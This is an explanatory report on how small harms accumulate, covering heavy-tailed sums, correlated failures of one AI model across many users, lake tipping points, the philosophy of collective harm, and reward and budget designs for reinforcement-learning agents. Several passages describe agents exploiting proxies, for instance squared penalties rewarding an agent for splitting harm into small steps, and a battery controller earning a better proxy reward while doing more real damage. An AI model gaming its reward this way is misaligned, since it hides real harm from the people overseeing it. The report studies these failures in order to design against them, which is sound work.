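If the increments are exponential, Cramér's theorem describes how this happens. The proof multiplies the original density by e^(sx), which makes large values more likely, and rescales the result into a probability distribution. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the new distribution is also exponential, with mean 1/(1 − s), so s = 1/3 gives the required mean of 1.5. The increments behave almost as if they had come from this new distribution. The largest is typically about 8, compared with about 5 in an ordinary set of 100.

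If they follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and mean 1, the likeliest explanation is that 99 increments were ordinary and one was about 50. Nair and colleagues call this the *principle of a single big jump*. For a mean of μ and a total above an, it gives the approximation

P(sum > an) ≈ n × P(one increment > (a − μ)n)

With n = 100, a = 1.5 and μ = 1, the right side is 100 × P(increment > 50) = 100 × (0.5/50)², or 1%.

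| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the total reaches 150 | 6 in a million | about 1 in 100 |
| Largest increment when the total is 150 | about 8 | about 50 |
| Average of the other 99 | 1.4 | about 1 |
| Median increment (ordinary value) | 1.04 (0.69) | 0.71 (0.71) |

Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, prove a strong version of the result in the Pareto column. In the limit, learning that the total is huge changes only the distribution of the largest increment. The others remain independent draws from the original distribution.

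This result holds in the limit, but real totals are finite. *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum* (2018) simulates sequences whose total is held far above its mean. Most have a single jump about as large as the excess over the mean, but one of the plotted sequences has two large jumps.

### What an average can warn of

Suppose an analyst checks the running total halfway through, after 50 increments. The expected value is 50, with a usual standard deviation of 7. In the exponential case the total will be near 75, which is 3.5 standard deviations too high and would set off any sensible alarm. In the Pareto case the large increment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, so half the time it has not yet occurred after 50 increments, and one time in ten it has not occurred after 90. Until it does, the total stays close to its expected value, and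 the average and median increments both look normal.

The two cases also call for different prevention. Making every increment 10% smaller cuts the chance of the total reaching 150 about 600-fold in the exponential case, but by less than half in the Pareto case. Capping each Pareto increment at 10 lowers the average by only 2.5%, but makes a total of 150 roughly a thousand times less likely. Small improvements to every interaction are therefore a good defence against conspiracies, where many small steps cause the failure, while hard limits on what one action can do are a good defence against catastrophes, where one large step causes it.

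Better statistics do not fully solve the monitoring problem. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, shows that the ordinary average is a poor estimate of the mean for heavy-tailed data and describes two replacements. One trims the outliers before averaging, and the other splits the data into groups and takes the median of the group averages. Both limit the influence of extreme values, so an alarm based on either would react more slowly than one based on a plain average to a single large increment that causes failure.

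We need data to determine which principle fits a given AI harm, but we can make a first guess from the mechanism. A worker who delegates one claim loses at most the practice she would have had from it, so lost skill probably accumulates by conspiracy, through many small steps. An AI agent that can move money or delete records can do more harm in one action than in a year of ordinary mistakes, so failure seems more likely to come from a catastrophe, a single large step.

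Small steps can also produce heavy tails if they multiply rather than add. Wierman notes that multiplicative processes almost always do this, and that even the product of two exponential variables is heavy-tailed. Suppose a person's losses grow or shrink each week by a random factor, typically around 20% either way. After 100 weeks, about one person in forty would have losses at least 50 times the median. None of them would have had a remarkable week, but an average over all users would depend mostly on a few people.

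### When one model serves millions

All these results assume that the increments are independent. Independence is doubtful when the increments come from one AI model with many users, because the same flaw can affect all of them at once.

Suppose a service has a million users, each with a one in a thousand chance of suffering 1 point of harm on any day. If the harms are independent, the daily total is about 1,000 points, with a standard deviation of 32. If they all come from a shared fault that appears on one day in a thousand, the total is zero on most days and a million on the bad one. The long-run average and the risk to each user are the same in both cases, but correlation makes a harm that is light-tailed for individuals catastrophic for the population. A support service that can handle 2,000 cases a day would practically never fail if the harms were independent, but would fail about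 once every three years if they came from the shared fault.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly such errors go together. The experiment had AI agents bet on the answers to 50 questions and recorded which ones each agent got wrong. Errors of agents built on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth:

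N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.68, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. A market of ten honest agents answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent, because the ten were too often all correct or all wrong on the same question.

That figure does not carry over directly to millions of users. The agents all answered the same questions, while users mostly ask different ones, so a fault hits many users at once only if it affects many kinds of request. Part of the correlation may also come from the questions, since two unrelated models will both fail on one that is hard for everyone. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions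 are included. This is a good reason not to blame the models' design for all of the agreement. It matters less for accumulated harm, because a regulator or support service has to deal with simultaneous failures whatever made them simultaneous.

Correlation also removes a source of early warning. If 200 claims workers lose skill independently at the rates in the gamma model, about one will have reached the threshold by day 100 and about 21 by day 150, so their manager sees the problem long before the typical worker fails. If all 200 have exactly the same increments, they all reach the threshold at the same time. Counting failures then gives no warning, although regular skill tests would still show the decline.

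Real workforces lie somewhere between these extremes, and an employer can move away from the second by giving some staff a different model, or by rolling out updates to one group at a time and comparing the results. An organisation has little reason to do this if it considers only its own performance. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off through correlated failures. But the same paper also cites work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so an insurer could use two of them without settling fewer claims correctly.

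## Thresholds, recovery and the cost of one more small step

The thresholds so far have been fixed numbers, such as the 10% rise in current that counts as failure for a laser. A threshold can also arise from feedback, when damage beyond a certain level produces new damage faster than recovery removes it. Shallow lakes are a well-studied example.

Fertiliser and waste water carry phosphorus into a lake. The water stays clear for a long time, then suddenly turns a murky green. *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000) describes the feedback that causes this change. Phosphorus feeds microscopic algae, the algae keep light from reaching the lake bed, and the plants there die. Water fleas that eat algae disappear along with the plants, so the algae multiply further.

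### How feedback creates a threshold

One equation captures the essentials. It follows x, the amount of phosphorus in the algae:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

The left side is the rate at which x changes. The first term, a, is the load, the phosphorus that arrives from farms and towns per unit of time. In the claims worker example, x corresponds to the damage state and a to the flow of increments. The second term, bx, is recovery, where b is now a recovery rate rather than the threshold it was in the previous section. Recovery covers phosphorus that sinks to the bottom, flows out or ends up in other organisms. The third term is phosphorus that the lake bed releases back into the water. This term is tiny while x is small, rises most steeply around x = 0.58 and approaches 1 as x grows.

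The lake settles at a value of x where the three terms cancel out. With b = 0.52, there are one or two such stable states, depending on the load:

| Load (a) | Clear state (x) | Threshold (x) | Murky state (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | none | none |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | none | none | 1.47 |

At a load of 0.05 the lake has two stable states, clear and murky, a property called *bistability*. If x is between 0.13 and 0.58, the lake loses more phosphorus than it gains, and x falls to 0.13. If x is between 0.58 and 1.31, the load and the release from the lake bed together exceed the losses, and x rises to 1.31. The threshold is therefore 0.58, although it does not appear in the equation.

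As the load increases, the clear state rises and the threshold falls until they meet at x = 0.31, at a load of about 0.074. Above this critical load, the clear state no longer exists and x climbs to about 1.44.

At first, x can rise slowly. If the load rises from 0.073 to 0.075 and stays there, x takes about 70 units of time to go from 0.28 to 0.5, and only 14 more to reach 1. Farmers would save the lake if they cut the load to 0.05 while x is still below 0.58, but for most of that time they would see little reason to cut it.

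### Why recovery takes a larger reversal

After a collapse, bringing the load back to 0.073 has almost no effect, because the murky state is also stable at that load. The load has to fall below about 0.020, 73% less than the load that caused the collapse, before x drops from 0.96 to 0.04. Undoing a collapse therefore takes a larger change in load than causing it did, a property called *hysteresis*. Between 0.020 and 0.074, the lake's state depends on its history as well as its current load.

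The size of the gap depends heavily on b. At b = 0.6, the value Mäler and colleagues use for most of their analysis, the lake collapses at a load of 0.1021 and recovers at 0.0898, so cutting the load by 12% is enough to reverse the collapse. From about 0.65 upwards there is no jump. At 0.5 or below, the collapse is irreversible. With b = 0.48, for example, a collapsed lake stays at x = 1.33 even if the load falls to zero. The only remedy then is to change b, for instance by releasing a type of fish that alters the food web. Estimates of the parameters vary considerably between lakes, so a manager may not know in advance which case applies.

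In *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, Janse, Domis and colleagues used a more detailed model, with nutrient cycles and a simplified food web. They also describe a critical load for recovery that is often lower than the one for collapse. The Resilience Alliance, a research network, lists the shift in Danish lakes in its database as "demonstrated" and "reversible with hysteresis".

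### Tipping caused by noise

A lake can also collapse while its load is still below 0.074. If a storm washes in enough phosphorus to push x over the threshold, the lake continues to the murky state even after the storm has passed. The rise in x needed to cause this shrinks as the load increases, from 0.45 at a load of 0.05 to 0.16 at 0.07 and 0.06 at 0.073.

*On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (2023) adds continuous random noise to the equation, with a strength proportional to x. Suppose instead that the noise has a constant strength σ of 0.02, and treat the pull back towards the clear state as proportional to the distance from it. At a load of 0.05, x then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the threshold is 17 standard deviations from the clear state. At a load of 0.07, it is 3.6 standard deviations away. At 0.073, it is less than one away, so the lake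 will probably tip before long, even though it would be stable without noise.

A legal limit just below the critical load would give little protection, because extra phosphorus that does not tip the lake still reduces the size of the storm needed to tip it.

### Slow recovery as an early warning

A system close to this kind of threshold takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. If y is a small deviation from the clear state, it shrinks at the rate

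dy/dt = −λy, where λ = b − 2x/(1 + x²)²

At the critical load λ reaches zero, so the lake no longer returns. Two other signs appear as λ falls towards zero. New disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, so the variance of x, which is σ²/2λ, rises. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, because the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart, or *autocorrelation*, is e^(−λ), which approaches 1.

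| Load | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance, compared with load 0.01 | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.76 |
| 0.07 | 7.2 | 5 | 0.91 |
| 0.073 | 20 | 14 | 0.97 |

Most of the increase in variance comes late in the approach to the critical load. Raising the load from 0.01 to 0.05 covers nearly two thirds of the way there, yet the variance less than doubles.

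Some evidence for these signs comes from outside models. In a rare test on a whole ecosystem, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues found slowing down before abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate (*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, 2008).

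But Kefi (2013) notes that researchers have mostly looked for indicators in model systems that have a catastrophic shift. This cannot show how often the same signs appear in systems that never collapse. The lake equation can produce a false alarm. With b = 0.66, no load makes the lake jump, but at a load of about 0.13 a disturbance takes 66 units of time to halve. This is over three times as long as it takes in a lake that is about to collapse, with b = 0.52 and a load of 0.073.

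Changes in the weather can also make the common indicators misleading. Boettner and Boers (2022), in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise*, point out that these indicators rely on the assumption of white noise, in which each disturbance is unrelated to the one before. Variance and autocorrelation can rise when wet spells become longer, even if the lake still recovers as fast as before. If storms become milder, the variance may stay flat while recovery slows.

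Variance is a less reliable indicator than autocorrelation. Close to a transition, fluctuations become so slow that a short record captures only part of one, and analysts may then systematically underestimate the variance, according to *Robustness of variance and autocorrelation as indicators of critical slowing down* (2012). Before past climate transitions, variance rose in some records and fell in others, whereas autocorrelation rose towards the transition in all of the paper's analyses.

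Analysts can also miss a real slowdown by measuring the wrong thing. Lohmann and Gottwald (2025) argue in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* that in systems with many variables, the slowdown may not show up in every quantity. The theory also covers only some kinds of collapse. Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics* that the main reason to expect a warning assumes small, continuous, normally distributed noise. A single huge storm can tip a lake that showed no sign of slowing down, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety.

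### The expected cost of one step

Nobody knows the exact critical load of a real lake, so the harm from one more tonne of phosphorus is uncertain. If exactly one of the next M steps will trigger a harm H, and each is equally likely to do so, the expected harm of each step is H/M. Suppose a collapse would cost €100 million and the critical load is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 1,000 tonnes. Each tonne then has an expected cost of €100,000, although 999 of them will trigger nothing. Each safe step raises the expected cost of the next one. After 900 tonnes without a collapse, the critical load must lie in the remaining 100, so the next tonne has an expected cost of €1 million.

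Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, applies this reasoning to everyday choices. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. A shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed. The result is the same for any order size T, because the chance of triggering an order is 1/T and the order is for T chickens.

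Kagan then corrects a detail that matters for blame. Whether a purchase made a difference depends on the day's final total, not on the buyer's place in the queue. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, each of them makes a difference, because the second order would not have gone out without all 50 purchases. If 67 people do, none of them makes a difference, not even the fiftieth, because the next customer would have triggered the order instead.

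This argument seems not to apply to Parfit's torturers, who each raise the voltage applied to a victim by an undetectable amount. Each can say that the pain would have been just as bad without him. If that is true, his act has no chance of triggering anything, and its expected harm is zero.

Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Nefsky replies in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that this does not explain which acts belong to the set. A torturer can ask why his act should count as part of the set if it adds nothing to the pain.

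Kagan argues instead that the case is impossible as described. Suppose a dial with a thousand settings controls the voltage, and someone asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. At zero he says no. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would still have to say no at the thousandth. So at least one notch must change how he feels. The change may be so slight that he reports mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten, and misses the difference when he compares the two settings directly. On Kagan's view, every harm of this kind has triggers, and anyone who does not know where they are should treat each step as causing an average share of the total harm.

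### Buffers between an action and its effect

Kagan's reasoning is weak where it assumes that every step is equally likely to be the trigger. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. By Kagan's reasoning, each purchase should lead to about one more shirt. But if sales vary normally around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500 (an illustrative figure), the chance that one purchase is decisive is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of a purchase is therefore practically zero, even though a decisive one would add 5,000 shirts.

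Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers. Wholesalers can sell surplus meat for dog food, and many ranchers respond to bad market conditions by feeding their cattle less. Turning off the lights at home slightly changes the voltage in the neighbourhood, but the power station does not detect the change.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and that a rarer trigger generally sets off a larger change. Richard's customer has unusually good information, because the customer knows the sales history and the exact trigger point. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds in the global chicken market. Lower profits may also discourage investment years later, which a calculation about this month's orders leaves out. Finally, the expected effect does not have to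 equal the average effect for the purchase to be wrong. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected effect of 0.01 chickens is enough.

In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to breach a buffer. He thinks the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are equally reasons for the whole group not to bother. If so, a large buffer does not create a conflict between what is right for each person and what is right for the group.

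Hedden seems right about shoppers, but his reply depends on their not knowing how far away the threshold is. A company that logs every use of its AI assistant might be able to estimate that distance, and should use the estimate instead of H/M. Hedden also accepts that his argument could fail if someone arranges a system so that demand stays far from the trigger point. Engineers do this with safety margins, such as the fivefold one that Slange and colleagues recommend for welded joints. One more ordinary load on such a joint does almost no harm as long as someone maintains the margin, but any estimate of the load's effect should include the resources needed to maintain it.

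Another problem arises when the damage keeps rising. If everyone else keeps driving, their emissions would take the climate past the same threshold a moment later even without my trip. In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh argues that such pre-emption is a problem even if tiny contributions do count in expectation. Each step then only makes the harm happen slightly sooner. If 1,000 steps arrive every day and a collapse costs €1 million for each day it lasts, one step brings the collapse forward by a thousandth of a day and so costs €1,000, however large the total harm.

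Nefsky identifies an exception in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. If global emissions levels peak and then decline, and the peak coincides with a threshold, each drive determines whether the world crosses it. She considers this very unlikely for the climate. The exception seems more relevant to systems that recover, such as the lake, where x can level off just below the threshold and a little more load can determine whether the lake ever collapses.

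### Harms with no sharp threshold

Nefsky also doubts that every harm has a trigger. Chappell, in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), quotes two of her examples. In one, villagers overfish a lake until the fish can no longer replace themselves. There may be no precise number of fish at which the population stops being healthy, in which case no single catch ruins it. In the other, someone raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time on a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. Close to one kilovolt, the meter could switch at any moment. When it does, the immediate cause is probably a mechanical or environmental fluctuation rather than the last nanovolt.

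Chappell answers that although "healthy" is vague, the number of young fish is precise. Each catch, or every few catches, makes the population a little less able to replace itself, so the harm comes in degrees. Given the fluctuation that occurred, the meter must have had a lowest voltage at which it would have switched, so one of the earlier nanovolts made the difference even if the last one did not.

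The noisy lake model supports Chappell's view. Whether a particular storm tips the lake depends on a precise level of x, but nobody knows which storm will come, so each extra unit of load raises the chance of collapse smoothly. A price on load can therefore be based on that chance, without anyone finding the exact threshold.

For pain, Hedden offers a neater argument than Kagan's. If every setting were *exactly* as painful as the one before, the thousandth would be exactly as painful as zero, which is absurd. But every setting can be indistinguishable from the one before, because differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. So the victim's failure to feel a difference between neighbouring settings does not show that there is none.

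Hedden nevertheless rejects Kagan's claim that all collective harms have triggers. Two outcomes may be *on a par*: neither is better, but they are not exactly equal, as might be true of two very different careers. A series of outcomes can then end worse than it began even though no outcome is worse than the one before it. Hedden argues that one attractive rule for decisions under parity would still forbid the steps, but H/M alone would not measure the harm of each step.

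Others try to do without an exact probability or an exact trigger. *Re-defining Sustainability* introduces a chapter by Howard Nye, who defends expected consequences with imprecise probabilities. This would give a range of prices instead of one. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) holds that there is a reason to refrain from an act that brings a harm closer, even if the act makes no difference to whether the harm occurs. For the lake, this would mean charging for how much closer an act brings it to the threshold.

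### Setting a price

If P(N) is the chance of a collapse when the total number of steps is N, the expected harm of one more step is

H × [P(N + 1) − P(N)]

Kagan's H/M applies to the special case in which every step raises the chance of collapse by the same amount. Suppose instead that the critical load is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 tonnes a year and a standard deviation of 100 tonnes, and that a collapse again costs €100 million.

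| Total load (tonnes a year) | Chance of collapse | Expected harm divided by total load | Cost of one more tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00003% | €0.06 | €1.50 |
| 800 | 2.3% | €2,800 | €54,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | €50,000 | €400,000 |

A flat price of €100,000 a tonne would be far too high at 500 tonnes, as Budolfson's argument implies, and far too low at 1,000. The last column gives the right price for discouraging one more tonne, which is the same for every farmer by Kagan's point about totals. This price is not suitable for sharing out the bill, because at 800 tonnes it would raise €43 million to cover an expected loss of €2.3 million.

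Nefsky's work on climate suggests that no charge per action can be enough. She compares Ms. Lavish, who takes her SUV out for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If a trip by each woman produces the same emissions and enjoyment, the two trips have the same expected utility, so either both are wrong or neither is. Yet most people would object only to Ms. Lavish's way of life. Nefsky concludes that we need an "imperfect" obligation, which requires enough restraint overall but leaves people some choice about where. For a regulator, this is closer to an allowance than to a charge on each trip.

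Near a threshold, an allowance has a practical advantage over a price because it limits the total directly, while a price does so only if people respond as expected. The margin for error can be small. In Mäler and colleagues' main example, which balances farming against clean water, the best phosphorus load is 0.1, 2% below the level at which the lake collapses. Two communities that choose their loads separately can end up at 0.1012 with a clear lake, or at 0.2108 with a murky one. A constant tax on phosphorus can steer communities towards the best state if only a few share the lake, but Mäler and colleagues find no guarantee that it will if many do.

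## Reward functions that keep account of accumulated damage

A tax on phosphorus works because it comes out of farmers' profits. The developer of a reinforcement-learning agent can likewise subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action does harm. But several common ways of writing a reward give slow harm almost no weight.

### How a reward can hide slow harm

Discounting reduces the weight of harm that arrives late. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of 1,000 at step 1,000 counts as 1,000 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.04, so an agent would accept that loss in exchange for an immediate gain of 0.05. With a factor of 0.999, the same loss counts as 368. Developers often choose the factor because training runs well with it, so they may set how much future harm matters to the agent without considering that harm.

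When a penalty has a tolerance, harm that accumulates in small amounts can go unpenalised. Suppose a developer penalises an assistant only for claims that lower the worker's skill by more than 0.1 points, because smaller effects seem negligible. If each claim she hands over lowers her skill by 0.05 points, then after 400 claims she has lost 20 points, before any recovery, and the assistant has received no penalty.

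Training with squared penalties, which engineers like because they penalise large errors most heavily, also rewards an agent for splitting harm into small steps. One step that does 1 unit of harm receives a penalty of 1² = 1. A hundred steps that each do 0.01 units receive 0.0001 apiece, or 0.01 in total. In general, splitting the same harm into n equal steps divides the total penalty by n.

A penalty proportional to the harm removes this incentive, since both plans then cost 1. But like a flat price on phosphorus, it charges too little once further damage becomes more dangerous. The remedy is also the same: decide what the *total* damage should cost, and charge each step for the increase. If a total of D should cost D², the charge for one step is

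D(t+1)² − D(t)²

For a hundred steps of 0.01, the penalties are 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0005 and so on, which add up to exactly 1. This is a *telescoping* sum, in which each step adds a term that the next step subtracts, so only the first and last terms remain. Discounting would stop the terms from cancelling, so the penalties have to count equally whenever they occur.

The designer needs D to calculate the charge, but the current insurance claim doesn't show how much skill the worker has already lost. *State augmentation* means adding a record of the relevant past to what the agent observes, so that its reward and choices can depend on that record.

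### Charging a battery for its history

Battery wear is a well-measured example of accumulated damage. A large battery earns money by absorbing and releasing electricity when the grid needs it, but each use wears it out a little. The amount of wear depends on how much of the battery's capacity each cycle uses. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lithium-ion battery that, for the same amount of energy, degrades ten times as much in cycles of nearly 100% of its capacity as in cycles of 10%.

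Rainflow counting can extract a battery's charge and discharge cycles from its full charging history. But a reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward at every step, and a charge level of 60% alone does not show whether the battery is in the middle of a shallow swing or near the end of a deep one.

Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, add the last three turning points to the state, meaning the charge levels at which the battery last switched between charging and discharging. If a swing of depth d costs Φ(d), the charge for one step is

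Φ(depth after the step) − Φ(depth before the step)

The controller measures depth from the latest turning point. When a small cycle closes inside a larger swing, the controller deletes the small cycle's two turning points and goes back to measuring from the one before them.

Suppose a battery charges from 20% to 60%, drops to 50%, then charges to 90%:

| Movement | Measured from | Total charge |
|---|---|---|
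| 20% to 60% | 20% | Φ(0.4) |
| 60% to 50% | 60% | Φ(0.1) |
| 50% to 60% | 50% | Φ(0.1) |
| 60% to 90% | 20% | Φ(0.7) − Φ(0.4) |

The two Φ(0.4) terms cancel, leaving Φ(0.7) + 2Φ(0.1). Rainflow counting gives the same total, from one charge of depth 0.7 and one full cycle of depth 0.1. Kwon and Zhu's proof that the penalties sum to the total damage generalizes this cancellation.

The step charges add up to exactly the cost of a cycle only if a swing of zero depth has zero cost. Kwon and Zhu use Φ(d) = αe^(βd), which equals α at zero depth, but their proof starts each cycle at a cost of zero. The difference matters most for shallow swings. With their values of α = 0.0045 and β = 1.3, ten swings of depth 0.1 cost 0.051 by the formula but only 0.006 by the step charges. One swing of depth 1 costs 0.017 by the formula and 0.012 by the step charges. The deep swing therefore costs less than the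 ten shallow ones under the formula, but more under the step charges. Subtracting α from Φ removes the disagreement, and the result at least agrees with Shi and colleagues that deep cycles do more damage for the same energy.

Three turning points are also too few when a small cycle sits inside a medium one that sits inside a large one. By the time the medium cycle closes, the controller has dropped the turning point it needs. Keeping a longer list of turning points would fix this.

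In tests the method still beat a simpler one. Kwon and Zhu trained two controllers on seven days of real electricity prices and grid signals. One used the step charges, and the other used a flat charge per unit of energy moved, based on the average damage in recent use. The flat charge is like judging an assistant's effect on skill by hours of use. Over 60 test days, the controller with the step charges earned a higher total reward on 73% of days, and on 82% when damage cost twice as much. Most of the gain came from reduced battery wear.

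In *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several batteries that share the grid's requests. Their reward uses one turning point per battery, the start of the swing in progress. They call it a proxy for damage and calculate the true rainflow damage only after training.

With two batteries of 100 units each and a real signal from the American grid operator PJM, the learned controller did 55% less damage than a rule that shares requests by battery size, and 22% less than a greedy rule that maximises only the next step's reward. In four of the smaller set-ups, the controller had learned to look ahead but did exactly as much damage as the greedy rule.

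One of Srinivasa and colleagues' artificial test cases shows the danger of a proxy. With batteries of 3 and 5 units, the learned controller got a 41% better reward than the rule based on battery size, but did 12% more damage. The researchers detected this because they measured the real damage separately. A developer who trained an assistant to protect users' skills, with hours of use as the proxy, would likewise need a separate test of skill.

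### A safe average can hide unsafe runs

To set a penalty, a designer has to know how much reward to subtract for a given amount of damage. A designer who knows only how much damage is too much can set a limit instead. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected total damage below a limit. A common way to train such a policy is to subtract a weighted damage penalty from the reward and adjust the weight until the average damage meets the limit.

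*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows the weakness of this approach with a small example. At each step, an agent can go left, which earns 1 point and does 1 unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. The limit on expected damage is 5.

The best policy without a memory goes left with probability 5/6 every time. It does exactly 5 units of damage on average, but a third of runs exceed that, and about one in 38 reaches 20 or more. A sixth of runs do no damage and earn nothing. If the designer instead requires that no run exceed 5 units, a policy without a memory can only go right immediately, because any fixed chance of going left will sometimes produce a long series of lefts.

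An agent that can see its remaining budget does much better. It starts with K = 5 and subtracts 1 for each unit of damage:

K(t+1) = K(t) − damage

The agent goes left while K, its remaining damage budget, is above zero, and then goes right. It now earns 5 points and does 5 units of damage in every run, so it avoids the dangerous runs and its average reward stays the same. Castellano and colleagues prove that an agent in this kind of problem needs to remember only its remaining budget, not the order or timing of past damage.

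They also show how to calculate the smallest budget with which an action is safe. The calculation assumes the worst possible outcome of each action, followed by the best available response. It therefore depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are, so an agent can learn the smallest safe budget from relatively few samples. Ignoring likelihood is a drawback outside small, closed systems. Almost any answer from a chat assistant has some tiny chance of doing harm, so guaranteeing that no run ever exceeds the budget would forbid nearly everything. A limit on the probability of exceeding the budget seems more realistic.

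### Budgets that leak

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn the budget into a wrapper that works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. If l(t) is the harm done at step t and γ is the discount applied to harm, the remaining budget z follows

z(t+1) = (z(t) − l(t)) / γ

Once z falls below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty at every step. In practice, Sootla and colleagues use a large finite penalty, which only approximates the guarantee. Because the agent observes z, a policy trained with one budget can also work with others.

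The division by γ is needed because the original limit applies to discounted harm, but it can stop the budget from limiting slow harm. Suppose the claims worker has a budget of 20 points and γ is 0.99 per day. If she loses 0.2 points of skill a day, the next day's budget is (20 − 0.2) / 0.99, which is 20 again. The budget never runs out, even though she has lost all 100 points of her skill after 500 days. A budget for permanent harm should therefore use no discounting.

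*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adapts the method to limits on the long-run average, for tasks that never end and have no discounting. This suits a service that runs for years, but a cap of 0.2 points a day on average would also let the worker lose everything, because a limit on the rate of loss is enough only if recovery can keep up with it.

If skill does recover, the budget should refill at the same pace. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which covers agents that learn from recorded data, allows the budget's update to depend on the current state, the action, the next state and the budget itself. A designer could therefore include the recovery equation from the start of this report in that update.

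A budget also has to last as long as the harm. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the safety state to language models as they generate text. This could stop a single answer from becoming gradually more harmful. It would not protect the claims worker if every conversation began with a full budget, because her loss of skill persists between conversations. Her budget would have to carry over from one conversation to the next and, if she used assistants from several companies, from one company to another.

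Finally, a designer can change the budget during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes two algorithms that automatically adjust the starting budget to reduce violations while the agent learns. A similar approach might suit a workplace, where managers could start with a small allowance for delegation and increase it only if staff keep their skills.

### Privacy budgets

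Privacy research has the most mature accounting system for small losses. A hospital may want to publish statistics without revealing whether any particular person was a patient. One statistic reveals very little, but someone who requests thousands can combine them to work out individual records.

*Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise to each answer. With parameter ε, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.01, the probability changes by at most about 1%.

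The simplest way to account for many queries is to add up their values of ε. This always gives a valid limit, but 10,000 queries at 0.01 each come to 100, and a factor of e^100 protects nobody. A result called *advanced composition* gives a much better limit in exchange for a small allowance δ, which is roughly the chance that the limit fails. For k queries, the total is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

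With δ at one in a million, 10,000 queries come to about 6.3.

| Queries at ε = 0.01 | Simple addition | Advanced composition, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 |

The saving arises because the answers are random. Some make it look slightly more likely that a given person is in the data and others less likely, so much of the leakage cancels. The first term in the formula is the part that remains after this cancelling, and it grows with the square root of the number of queries. The second term is a small, steady leak that never cancels. It contributes only 1 of the 6.3 at 10,000 queries, but about 100 of the 153 at a million.

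Even 6.3 is not strong protection, since it allows probabilities to change by a factor of more than 500. But a data holder can calculate the figure before releasing anything and refuse further queries once the budget is used up. The limit holds even if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. If the data holder resets the budget every day, however, the limit covers only one day's queries, and a patient's total exposure keeps growing.

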